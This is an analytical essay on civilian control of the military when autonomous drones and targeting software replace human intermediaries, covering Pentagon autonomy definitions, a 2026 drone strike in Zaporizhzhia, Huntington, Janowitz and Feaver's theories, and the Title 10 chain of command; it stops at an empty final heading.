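# Civilian control of the military and the chain of command over autonomous forces

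## The basic terms of civilian control and military autonomy

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected and appointed civilians decide on the use of armed force and the military carries out their decisions. In the United States, the Constitution makes the President commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and fund the forces, and write the rules that govern them. By statute, the operational chain of command runs by default from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to a combatant commander, who leads forces from several services in one region or for one function. Other rules reserve certain approvals to named offices. All of these laws and rules specify who gives orders and who approves them. Do they still secure civilian control if machines can carry out a President's order?

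The question is fairly new, because this law developed around armed forces made up of people. A President's order passes through staff officers, lawyers, commanders, pilots and gunners before it takes effect, and any of them can carry it out, question it, delay it or refuse it. Those who drafted the chain of command did not have to require the presence of these people, because no order could take effect without them. An autonomous force, meaning a military unit in which software does most of the sensing, deciding and attacking that subordinates used to do, would need far fewer of them.

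### Obedience and institutional control

"Civilian control" has two meanings. The first is obedience, in which generals follow the orders of the civilians above them and neither seize power nor run a war of their own. The second is institutional control, in which Congress, the courts, the civilian departments and the officer corps each hold some of the power over armed force, so that no one civilian can use that force alone.

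Obedience and institutional control usually go together, but soldiers can obey an elected civilian and still defeat institutional control. Suppose a President orders an Army battalion to close the Capitol on the morning Congress is due to vote on ending a war. If the battalion complies, it has fully obeyed the President, but Congress cannot use its constitutional power to vote for as long as the battalion stays.

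The people in a battalion might refuse such an order, but software that works as its makers intended will refuse only if someone has designed it to. Machines could therefore make the armed forces more obedient while weakening institutional control, and an observer who looked only at obedience would see the change as an improvement. The size of the change depends on how much of the work machines do.

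### Degrees of autonomy in a single weapon

The Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, classifies weapons by autonomy in its Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that the categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets rather than on how advanced the technology is. The definitions below come from the directive's January 2023 text, which a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Department to update within 90 days.

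Remotely operated weapons, which a person steers to the target, are at the low end of autonomy. Familiar examples are the first-person-view drones used in the war in Ukraine, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that hitting one target with one drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

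A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, a drone that can wait in the air before diving on its target and exploding (a "loitering munition"). Operators flew earlier versions for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive, when the guidance system could keep pursuing the selected target even if the radio link failed.

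The software in an operator-supervised weapon can choose and attack targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Anduril, a US defense company, has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop". But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. By that account, the Altius has the abilities of an operator-supervised weapon but is used as a semi-autonomous one.

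An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In Just Security's view, the Israeli Harpy arguably met this definition in the early 1990s, since it could detect enemy radar emitters and destroy them by itself. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the Pentagon directive's definition, which expressly includes operator-supervised weapons. A weapon the Pentagon calls autonomous may well have a person at a screen who can call it off.

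The Altius matters to civilian control because its hardware allows more autonomy than its operating procedure does. Someone with authority over the procedure could therefore take the operator's decision away without buying new drones. The number of people who must agree to an attack then depends on settings and rules, and few people outside the unit would see them change.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also less clear than the definitions suggest. It depends largely on how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". The directive's examples are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for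 single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, the directive does not make clear whether an operator has selected them. It is also unsettled how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

### Autonomy in the software that assigns targets

All these categories describe one weapon and its operator. CSIS distinguishes autonomy at this level, which it calls the "edge", from autonomy in the orchestration layer, the software that directs many weapons together. Such software merges reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield, keeps aircraft out of one another's way, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in the Donbas. The nearest American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which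 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made a formal program in March 2026. CSIS observes that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and does not yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones.

A hypothetical force of a hundred drones illustrates the difference. Each drone attacks only the target sent to it from a command post. While officers at the post choose the targets, this is a force of semi-autonomous weapons under human direction. If a program that ranks the targets and sends them out replaces the officers, no person selects targets any more, even though the drones themselves have not changed.

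CSIS proposes to count software that selects targets and orders attacks as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. It argues that such software already fits the directive's wording, because the test depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. In practice, people apply the test to the hardware that flies. The Congressional Research Service lists systems "that are not weapon systems" among those the directive leaves out, which a reader could cite to argue that command software is exempt. Just Security prefers clarification to a new definition, but it also finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fall.

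CSIS advocates faster American fielding, and some of its language about the race with Russia should be read with that in mind. Its distinction between autonomy in the weapon and autonomy in the orchestration layer holds up without the advocacy, and it matters because the two remove different intermediaries. Autonomy in the weapon removes a pilot or gunner, who sees one target and perhaps knows little of the plan behind it. The staff removed by autonomy in the orchestration layer see all the targets together and are best placed to notice that an operation as a whole has no lawful purpose.

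Full autonomy at this upper level is still mostly a forecast. CSIS expects it "eventually" in one passage and "soon" in another. In reported practice so far, software proposes and a person approves. Journalists described Lavender and The Gospel, two Israeli systems said to generate and rank targets, as working this way, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The Israeli military disputes the description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

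### How far autonomy had come in 2026

CSIS writes of individual weapons that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy," and that Russia had come closest with a drone called the V2U. But later in the same paper, CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "autonomy" means something more demanding in the first than in the second, and a strike in the summer of 2026 shows the difference.

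On July 6, about six small Russian drones flew toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation of the strike, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no person chose the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars in the wreckage. Its contents were not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognize and attack. Operators apparently sent the drone toward the station, and its software then looked for something like a propane tank.

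The missing antenna shows that nobody could have intervened after launch, but a drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The evidence that the drone selected its own target comes from the camera and the code, and the code was read by experts from Ukraine, a party to the war. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones from the attacks, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Still, Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, told the Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

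The CSIS finding does not hold under the directive's test. If the investigators are right, the drone selected and engaged a target after activation with no further action by an operator, and the Harpy had arguably done the same against radars three decades earlier. One could object that the operators had selected the petrol station and the software only picked a spot within it, which is the scattered-tanks problem again. CSIS has a higher standard in mind, a weapon that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the manner of attack itself. A drone that follows stored terrain images to a chosen place and looks for one class of object it was trained to recognise falls well short of that. The finding may therefore stand as CSIS meant it, but it does not support the broader claim that a person picks the target for every weapon now in use.

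Much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian report of September 2026, quotes a specialist who thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons and expects the operator to remain for years. In his account, the operator guides the drone to the target area, and the drone then searches for and identifies the target independently. If the drone also attacks without the operator's approval, it would count as autonomous under the directive.

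Autonomous weapons remain rare compared with ordinary ones. Russia and Ukraine both routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator designates the target and software keeps the weapon locked on for the final seconds, after jamming has cut the link. Ukraine's defense ministry reported in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and it maintains that a human decides to use the technology. Meduza, citing the former defense minister, reports that Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

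The United States has not said whether it fields offensive fully autonomous weapons. Just Security found no report of one in American service and no direct denial from the Department. Publicly known programs are moving in that direction. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed jet into production to fly alongside crewed fighters, and it describes the first aircraft as semi-autonomous. One of the two, the YFQ-42A, launched a live missile at a digital target in a test that the Air Force announced on November 30, according to SlashGear's *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles*.

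In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without such monitoring, an operator cannot supervise a weapon. The sample was small, however, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

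The Pentagon maintains that people remain in charge of the decision to use force, but an official account of its 2023 revision to Directive 3000.09 describes the aim more loosely. According to the account, on the site of the Department's manufacturing technology program, DoD ManTech, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. This is weaker than a promise that a human picks each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the Department's policy. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though some require approval from named senior officials. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, but broader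 human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sends a swarm into an area for a stated purpose, after determining that its use there is lawful, could meet that standard even if software chose every target, and the standard's wording does not require a second person to agree with him.

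## Why armed forces obey civilians, according to Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver

An army could overpower the civilians who command it, so its obedience needs an explanation. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the difficulty as reconciling a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask with one subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. In the best-known American explanations, Samuel Huntington credited the professional ethic of officers, Morris Janowitz their ties to the society they serve, and Peter Feaver their expectation that civilians will catch and punish disobedience. Each explanation relies on something that software lacks.

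### Huntington's bargain with the officer corps

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington treated military officers as members of a profession, like doctors or lawyers. He gave a profession three marks: expertise, responsibility and corporateness. The officer's expertise is the "management of violence", which means planning and directing armed force rather than firing a weapon. Responsibility means officers use this skill for society's benefit, not for whoever pays most. Corporateness means they form a distinct body with its own standards of entry and conduct. Huntington counted only officers as professionals, so enlisted soldiers play little part in his theory.

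Huntington proposed a bargain between professional officers and the government. Civilians decide whether to use force and for what purpose, and leave officers to plan and conduct operations. In return, the officers keep out of politics and serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". Huntington called this objective control. He thought it would weaken the military politically but not in battle, because officers who were free of politics could concentrate on becoming good at war.

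The opposite is subjective control, in which civilians secure obedience by making the military resemble themselves. Kasurak (2020), in *Huntington in Canada*, summarizes it as making the military in the image of society. But civilians seldom agree, so in practice the military comes to resemble and serve one civilian group, such as a party, a social class or a branch of government. If a ruling party promotes only its own members to general, those generals will obey the party while it governs, but they may not obey an opposition that wins an election because, unlike politically neutral officers, they have a stake in who wins.

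Huntington's bargain still influences how American officers understand their work. The political scientist Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, traces the US military's prevailing norms to it. She quotes Major General William Rapp, a former head of the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers had been "raised on Huntingtonian logic" since they were lieutenants.

Huntington also believed that liberal values weakened a country militarily, and that the United States could stay secure through a long Cold War only by becoming more conservative, as its officers already were. Atkinson (2023) finds it paradoxical that Huntington begins his book by asking officers to obey any lawful government and ends it by recommending military values to everyone. Feaver later pointed out that American society became more liberal during the Cold War, with the civil rights movement, larger welfare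 programs and stronger court protection of individual rights. The United States still prevailed. This counts against Huntington's claim about society, but the bargain between officers and civilians could still work even if that claim is wrong.

### Objections to separate civilian and military spheres

One objection to the bargain is that it assumes the obedience it is meant to explain. Huntington held that professional officers obey civilians, but his definition of a professional officer includes willingness to obey. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's ideas suit African democracies, avoids this circularity by saying that officers submit in return for freedom from interference in their own field. On this account, obedience depends on an incentive as well as an ethic.

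Eliot Cohen objected to the role the bargain gives civilians. In *Supreme Command* (2002), he called objective control the "normal" theory of civil-military relations and argued that successful war leaders had not followed it. Lincoln and Churchill, two of his examples, questioned their generals closely about operations and overruled them when they found the answers unsatisfactory. In Cohen's view, military decisions at every level have political consequences, so a civilian who leaves operations to the professionals gives up part of the control that an election conferred. The historian Richard Kohn similarly argued that objective control may reduce the military's part in politics but also reduces civilian control over military affairs.

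The historical record supports Cohen's claim that civilians have often ignored the boundary. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) repeats his observation that practice has often violated the normal theory, and The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) suggests that the theory may have matched reality in only a few American cases. The Strategy Bridge also explains that the boundary is hard to keep because political leaders usually need military detail before they can decide whether to fight, or for what. They need to know what a campaign would cost, how likely it is to succeed and how it would affect commitments elsewhere.

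A defender of Huntington can reply that he was recommending an arrangement rather than describing one. He acknowledged that American practice fell between his two types of control, and he thought military professionalism suffered for it. He also left policy and grand strategy to civilians. This answers the charge that he got history wrong, but not Cohen's argument that he put the boundary between civilian and military authority in the wrong place. A few selected examples of wartime leaders cannot settle that argument, because civilian interference in military decisions has sometimes gone badly.

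Brooks is more concerned with how the bargain affects officers. She argues that Huntington's norms weaken the military's political neutrality, civilian control of operations and the country's ability to win its wars. The norms weaken neutrality because officers who think of professionals as apolitical by definition may not notice when their own acts are political. For example, a general who resigns in protest can turn the public against a policy, limiting what an elected President can do, while believing that he has stayed out of politics.

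Brooks collects survey results that show how common such views have become. In the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at high levels thought it appropriate for an officer to resign in protest over an "unwise" order. By 2013 the figure was 63 percent, and 23 percent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. In Heidi Urben's survey of more than 4,000 serving Army officers, about a quarter considered it appropriate for active-duty personnel to criticize elected officials publicly. Because the orders in the veterans' survey were "unwise", not unlawful, the respondents were claiming a right to overrule civilians on policy. But the first two figures come from retired people answering a hypothetical question, so they are weak evidence of what a serving general would do.

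The division of labor itself damages both civilian oversight and strategy. In a separate essay, *The Real Threat to Civilian Control of the Military*, Brooks argues that professional culture leads officers to resent civilians who intervene in battlefield decisions. During the 2009 review of the Afghan war, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large and controversial troop increase. Ten years later he said that he had needed the troops as a "technician" and that the war itself had been the civilians' responsibility. To Brooks, this shows how an officer can master operations and feel little responsibility for whether they achieve anything.

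Brooks grants that the same norms provide a baseline of nonpartisanship and deference to civilians. She considers the reply, on Huntington's behalf, that doctors may lobby on health policy but an officer's client is the whole nation, which has a greater interest in civilian control than in hearing officers argue. She accepts that the limits of dissent are open to debate, but objects that Huntington discouraged the debate by giving officers a rule without explaining where it applies.

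### Janowitz's officer as a member of society

Janowitz, a sociologist, thought the separation Huntington wanted was neither possible nor desirable. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued that war and peace had become hard to tell apart. When any clash might end in a nuclear exchange, an officer could not simply pursue victory and leave politics to others. Janowitz therefore wanted the military to become a "constabulary force", always ready to act but "committed to the minimum use of force", as The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* quotes him. Its aim would be workable international relations, not victory, so its officers would need to understand politics to judge how much force served that aim.

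Janowitz argued that officers obey because they share the values of the society they serve. He agreed with Huntington that they should avoid party politics, but he expected education and a sense of military honor to restrain them, while Huntington relied on isolation. Some writers describe Janowitz's view as a form of subjective control because it makes officers more like civilians. That label can mislead, since Janowitz wanted officers to absorb the values of society as a whole, while the danger in subjective control comes from loyalty to one part of it.

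*Military Mission*, a 1960 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, observes that automation in new weapons and the growing destructiveness of war both weaken the distinction between military and civilian roles. It adds that an army which depends on large numbers of draftees stays under strong civilian influence. The United States ended the draft in 1973, which removed one of the ties between the military and society that Janowitz's account could rely on. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre similarly says that Australia's professional soldiers have arguably grown apart from society since the Vietnam War.

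Feaver objects that shared values do not explain how civilians control the military from day to day. A general may share his country's values and still believe that the President's plan will get soldiers killed for nothing. Neither Huntington nor Janowitz offers much guidance on what civilians can do then, beyond hoping that he defers.

### Feaver's model of working and shirking

In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) analyses civilians and the military with a model that economists use for employers and employees. Civilians are the principal, who wants something done, and the military is the agent hired to do it, who knows more about the job and may have other aims. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and officers choose whether to "work", meaning to do what civilians want as fully as they can, or to "shirk".

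Officers can work hard and still be shirking if they pursue a goal other than the one civilians set. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* lists disobedience, foot-dragging and press leaks meant to undercut a policy as forms of shirking. Officers can also shirk when giving advice, by exaggerating the cost of a mission they dislike. *Agency Theory* compares the civilian's position to that of a car owner who must ask the mechanic which repairs the car needs.

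Officers in this model care about policy, their own autonomy and honor. A strong sense of honor makes shirking less attractive, so Feaver's model includes Huntington's professional ethic as one influence among several. Whether officers shirk also depends on whether they expect civilians to find out and punish them. Feaver did not take punishment for granted, as economists usually do, because the people to be punished are armed.

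The condition fits on one line. The symbols here are not Feaver's own, but they follow his reasoning. Let *g* be the officers' gain from shirking compared with working, after any loss of honor. Let *d* be the chance that civilians detect the shirking, *r* the chance that they punish it once detected, and *c* the cost of the punishment to the officers. Officers who weigh these things will shirk when

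*g* > *d* × *r* × *c*

and work when the right-hand side is larger.

In an example with invented numbers, a President orders a base closed within 30 days. The generals want to keep it and could stretch the job to a year by reporting one obstacle after another. The delay is worth 10 to them. The President reads only their written reports, so the chance of detection is 0.4. They put the chance of punishment after detection at 0.5, and the punishment, early retirement at a lower rank, would be a loss of 40 to them. The expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so they delay.

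If the President sends inspectors to the base, the chance of detection rises to 0.8 and the expected punishment to 16, so the generals close the base on time. Inspections take effort and cause resentment, so they make sense only if the President values prompt closure enough to accept both. Honor can also make the generals comply, with less effort and resentment. If they think it dishonorable to deceive a President, and their gain from delay drops to 5, the original expected punishment of 8 is enough to deter them without inspections.

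Inspections can also fail. Suppose the generals decide the President is too weak politically to punish them, and the chance of punishment falls to 0.2. Even with inspectors present, the expected punishment is only 0.8 × 0.2 × 40 = 6.4, so generals who gain 10 by delaying will delay again. Feaver explained the friction of the 1990s this way. After the Cold War, civilians found it easier to monitor closely, officers expected less punishment, and the two sides disagreed more about what the military should do. Close monitoring and shirking therefore rose together, which is hard to explain if professionalism alone produces obedience.

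Civilians have many ways to change these quantities. They can delegate less, for instance by tightening the rules of engagement, or screen the people who become officers. They can hold audits and hearings, which Feaver called "police patrols". They also benefit from "fire alarms", his term for outsiders who watch the military for their own reasons, such as journalists, rival services and draftees. Punishments range from a private rebuke or a budget cut to dismissal and court-martial, but civilians do not always use them. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares Douglas MacArthur, whom Truman dismissed, with Colin Powell, who kept his post after helping to defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay Americans serve openly.

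The model's main weakness is that nobody can observe most of its quantities directly. An analyst who sees officers comply can always conclude that they must have expected punishment, so the explanation fits any outcome unless there is separate evidence of what the officers believed. *Principled Agents* (2017) tries to improve the model by adding the culture of each service, which helps explain why the same incentives might affect the Army and the Navy differently.

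Punishment also depends on something the condition leaves out, which is the military's willingness to accept it. Feaver acknowledged this and thought that it might limit his model to established democracies. *Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that regional bodies can punish an army that its own government cannot. It cites the African Union's action against Mauritania after a coup in 2005, but reports that the action did not reverse the coup. Feaver's doubt seems justified, and it brings back part of Huntington's theory, because calculation keeps officers obedient only where they already accept that civilians have the right to dismiss them.

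### A force with few officers

Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver were explaining the behavior of people, so applying their theories to an autonomous force goes beyond what they wrote. The conclusions in the rest of this discussion are inferences from their arguments, except where a published work is cited.

Huntington's theory loses the most explanatory power when software replaces officers. Software can have expertise in a narrow sense, since it may guide a drone or match weapons to targets better than a staff officer could. But it has no responsibility to society and belongs to no professional body that could expel it for misconduct. Officers stay out of politics in return for autonomy because they value autonomy. A targeting program cannot make that bargain because it does not value anything it could receive in exchange.

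Some of the expertise would move to engineers, who decide what the software recognizes and how it ranks targets. Huntington (1963), in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession*, thought that new technology was making the management of violence more complex and that modern strategy required a substantial corps of professional officers. Automation could remove the need for such a corps. If a few commanders and several companies' engineers replaced a large staff, the people with the expertise would no longer share one code of conduct or answer to one profession. Engineers could in principle develop such a code, as doctors did, but until they do, Huntington's explanation covers only the commanders who remain.

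Janowitz's theory gives a more mixed result. Software has no social ties, and a force with few soldiers has few families, home towns and former draftees to connect it with the public. But many of the people who build the software are civilians who have never lived on a base, so in that respect the force might be closer to civilian society than an ordinary army. This tie is weaker than it looks, because Janowitz expected shared values to guide officers while they decided how much force to use. An engineer who finished the code two years before an operation has no part in that decision and may never learn that the operation took place.

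Feaver's condition does not predict how an ordinary targeting program will behave. Dismissal and prison do not punish a program, so the cost of punishment, *c*, is zero, which makes the whole right-hand side of the condition zero. A human agent would then have reason to shirk for any gain at all, but the program does not want a larger budget or fear for its life, so it has no gain from shirking in Feaver's sense either. Whether the software does what civilians want depends on how well people specified, built and tested it.

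Monitoring still matters because, although it cannot deter accidental failures in software, it lets someone correct the program before they happen again. Feaver wrote that civilians want the military to do what they asked, do it fully and do it competently. Software can fail on all of these by accident, for example by thoroughly pursuing a badly defined target class. Monitoring software may also be easier than monitoring people, since software can record each step. The record helps only if someone reads it and the people under examination cannot alter it.

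With autonomous forces, the people who command and build the machines are the ones who may be tempted to shirk, so they are the ones who have to face punishment. Commanders might loosen a setting to get quicker results, and a company might overstate what its product can do. Feaver had to adapt the economists' model because soldiers do not share in profits, but a company does, so the comparison with the mechanic fits it exactly. Civilians can cancel a company's contract, but military law does not ordinarily apply to its programmers as it does to officers. *How do We Watch the Watchers?* (Pimenta, 2023) provides some precedent for widening the model to include such people. It compares Brazil, France and the United States, and treats the civilian workforce of a defense ministry as a second agent beside the military. Adding contractors and programmers as further agents would be a larger extension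 of the same kind.

Automation would also change who can raise an alarm. A soldier who tells a reporter about a secret operation may be shirking from the President's point of view while giving Congress the only warning it gets. Fewer soldiers would mean fewer leaks, both harmful and useful, and less bargaining. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that tacit bargaining over how many resources a President commits to a crisis should become more common as new technology lets civilians watch operations more closely and officers see their autonomy shrink. A President with an autonomous force could skip part of that bargaining.

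Feaver would see advantages in an agent that never shirks. He held that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong", and he preferred officers who faithfully carry out a foolish policy to officers who wisely obstruct it. But his principle concerns civilians as a whole, and *Civilian Control of the Military* points out that the President shares responsibility for the military with Congress. The battalion that closed the Capitol for the President would be shirking its duty to Congress, its other principal.

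Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, describes delegation as nested, with the public delegating to the government and the government to the military. Elected officials, including the President, can therefore shirk too, by using the armed forces for purposes the public never approved. Perfect software would strengthen only the link between the government and the military. The public would gain from that if the President is serving it, but the software would also be more reliable than soldiers in carrying out orders that depart from the public's wishes.

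### Whether obedience to one civilian is subjective control

An autonomous force that does whatever one civilian orders might at first seem to satisfy Huntington better than any human army could. He wanted a politically neutral instrument. A machine is literally an instrument, and this one has no party, never campaigns and will not resign in protest.

Objective control required both neutrality and an independent military profession with authority over its own work. A force without officers has no such profession. When one civilian can direct every weapon and set every rule for its use, there is no separate military sphere for that civilian to respect. This arrangement maximizes civilian power by giving it to a single person. It is a form of subjective control, Huntington's term for increasing one civilian group's power over the military at the expense of other groups.

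A change of government would be the hardest test for an autonomous force. Huntington's officers serve whichever group holds legitimate authority, so they have to recognize who holds it. This is usually easy, but after a disputed election, or when a President defies a court, officers have to judge for themselves. Software accepts orders from whoever has the right credentials. If those credentials pass automatically to each lawful successor, the force keeps some of the neutrality Huntington wanted, although not the professional autonomy. If the current holder can keep them, or change the rule for passing them on, that person controls the force much as a party controls a party army.

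Perfect obedience to one civilian is probably best classed as subjective control if that civilian also controls the credentials, and as a hybrid that Huntington did not describe if the law controls them. Either way, advocates of institutional control will find it awkward to cite him in support. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington (1956) argued that the Constitution obstructs civilian control in the twentieth century, because its division of power between President and Congress draws officers into the quarrels between them and so endangers the officers' neutrality. A force with very few officers would have less neutrality to endanger, and the division of power would be one of the few remaining obstacles to a President who wanted to use the force unilaterally.

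## The path of an order under Title 10

Suppose the President decides to destroy a missile battery on a foreign coast, and the nearest suitable weapons are a hundred autonomous drones assigned to US Central Command, the combatant command for the Middle East. The President orders the strike as commander in chief under Article II of the Constitution. Whether Congress must also authorize the strike is a separate question. Article II does not describe how an order travels from the White House to a weapon, so Congress did that in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces.

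### From the President to the combatant commander

The order goes first to the Secretary of Defense. Section 113 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the Secretary the President's principal assistant on defense, with "authority, direction, and control" over the Department, subject to the President's direction. The President must choose a Secretary from civilian life and obtain the Senate's consent. Former regular officers must wait seven years after leaving active duty, or ten if they were generals or admirals.

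Section 113(d) lets the Secretary act through "such persons in, or organizations of" the Department as the Secretary designates, but the Secretary remains responsible for what they do. A computer program is neither a person nor an organization, so the clause gives no basis for delegating the decision to strike to one. But an office that relies on a program for nearly all its work is still an organization, and the Secretary could delegate to that office.

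Under section 162(b), the order then goes from the Secretary to the combatant commander. Section 163 lets the President route communications such as this order through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, and lets the Secretary ask the Chairman to oversee the combatant commands. But section 152(c) forbids the Chairman to exercise military command over any of the armed forces. If the Chairman passed on the strike order and added a second target on his own initiative, the addition would have no force as an order.

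Section 164 of Title 10, *Commanders of combatant commands*, makes the head of Central Command responsible to both the President and the Secretary for the command's missions. The President can assign those missions directly, and the Secretary can assign them with the President's approval. Section 164(c) gives the commander authority over "all aspects of military operations," including the power to organize and employ the assigned forces and to prescribe the chain of command below the commander.

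In the example, the commander might send the order to the general who leads Central Command's air forces. The general would then send it to a squadron, whose crews would launch the drones. Congress did not set these last steps, which depend on how the commander has organized the command.

### How the drones reach Central Command

The administrative chain would have to supply the drones before they could take part in any strike. The Congressional Research Service describes this chain as running from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Their departments recruit, train and equip the forces that the combatant commands use in operations. The Air Force would buy the drones, test them and train their crews, but it would not decide when to attack the missile battery.

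Under section 161 of Title 10, the President establishes combatant commands and prescribes their force structure, acting through the Secretary and with the Chairman's advice. President Trump created Space Command this way in December 2018, and President Obama approved the closure of Joint Forces Command in 2011. The President must notify and brief Congress within 60 days of creating or significantly changing a command, except when hostilities are under way or imminent, but Congress does not have to vote on the decision.

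Under section 162(a), the service secretaries assign to each combatant command the forces that the Secretary of Defense specifies. Until 2016, the law required them to assign "all forces", with exceptions. Congress changed this to "specified forces", so a new drone unit now stays with its military department until the Secretary of Defense specifies it for a combatant command. Moving the unit between commands requires the Secretary's authority and a procedure that the President has approved.

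Once the unit is assigned to Central Command, that command's leader has authority over it "except as otherwise directed by the Secretary of Defense". The Secretary could therefore assign the drones to Central Command but withhold authority over them from its commander. A commander who considers his authority over any assigned force too weak to command it effectively must promptly inform the Secretary, but the section does not require anyone to inform Congress.

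The two chains overlap in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Army's new Western Hemisphere Command is to supply Army forces to two combatant commands and also include U.S.-based troops controlled by the Secretary of the Army. CRS also found no public way for Congress to directly track each combatant command's spending, because the money usually goes through the military departments. To find the cost of Central Command's drone operations, a congressional committee would have to work it out from the departments' accounts.

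In *The Operational and Administrative Militaries*, Nevitt associates the operational chain with the executive and the administrative chain with Congress. This fits the statute, in which Congress regulates in detail how the departments build forces but, in section 162(b), lets the President change the route of an operational order.

### What the President can reroute

The route from President to Secretary to combatant commander is a default, because section 162(b) begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President". The President could bypass the Secretary and send the strike order straight to the head of Central Command. Section 164(c) contains a similar exception, so the President could also send the order directly to the drone squadron. Neither section requires the President to put such a direction in writing, give a reason or notify Congress.

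Section 162(b) also sets no limit on who may take the Secretary's place in the chain, but the Constitution may. Hayward, Kelly and Williams argue that the Commander in Chief Clause gives the President power over military operations and also obliges the President to accept accountability for them. They apply this to arrangements that would hand command of US forces to a foreign or international body. A similar argument could apply to giving the Secretary's place to an adviser who held no public office.

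The rules around section 162(b) differ in how much freedom they leave the President:

| Rule | Section | Can the President set it aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders run through the Secretary to the combatant commander | 162(b) | Yes, by directing otherwise |
| The combatant commander controls assigned forces and sets the chain below | 164(c) | Yes, and so can the Secretary |
| A combatant commander must have certain experience of working across the services | 164(a) | Yes, if the President determines that the national interest requires it |
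| The Secretary must be a civilian, with a waiting period for former regular officers | 113(a) | No |
| The Chairman may not exercise command | 152(c) | No |
| Forces move between combatant commands only on the Secretary's authority | 162(a)(3) | No |
| The President must tell Congress within five days of removing a combatant commander, and give the reason | 164(a)(3) | No |

Congress added the five-day notice in December 2025. The notice comes after the removal has taken effect, so it doesn't give Congress a chance to object beforehand.

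The rule on transfers looks stronger because it requires a particular official to act, but it cannot stop a President who is willing to replace that official with someone more compliant. Suppose the President wants to move the hundred drones from Central Command to Northern Command, whose area includes the United States. Only the Secretary can authorize the move, but the Secretary works under the President's direction, and the President can dismiss a Secretary who refuses. The rule still gives one civilian an opportunity to object, which can delay the President and cause a public quarrel.

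### Whether Congress could make the chain compulsory

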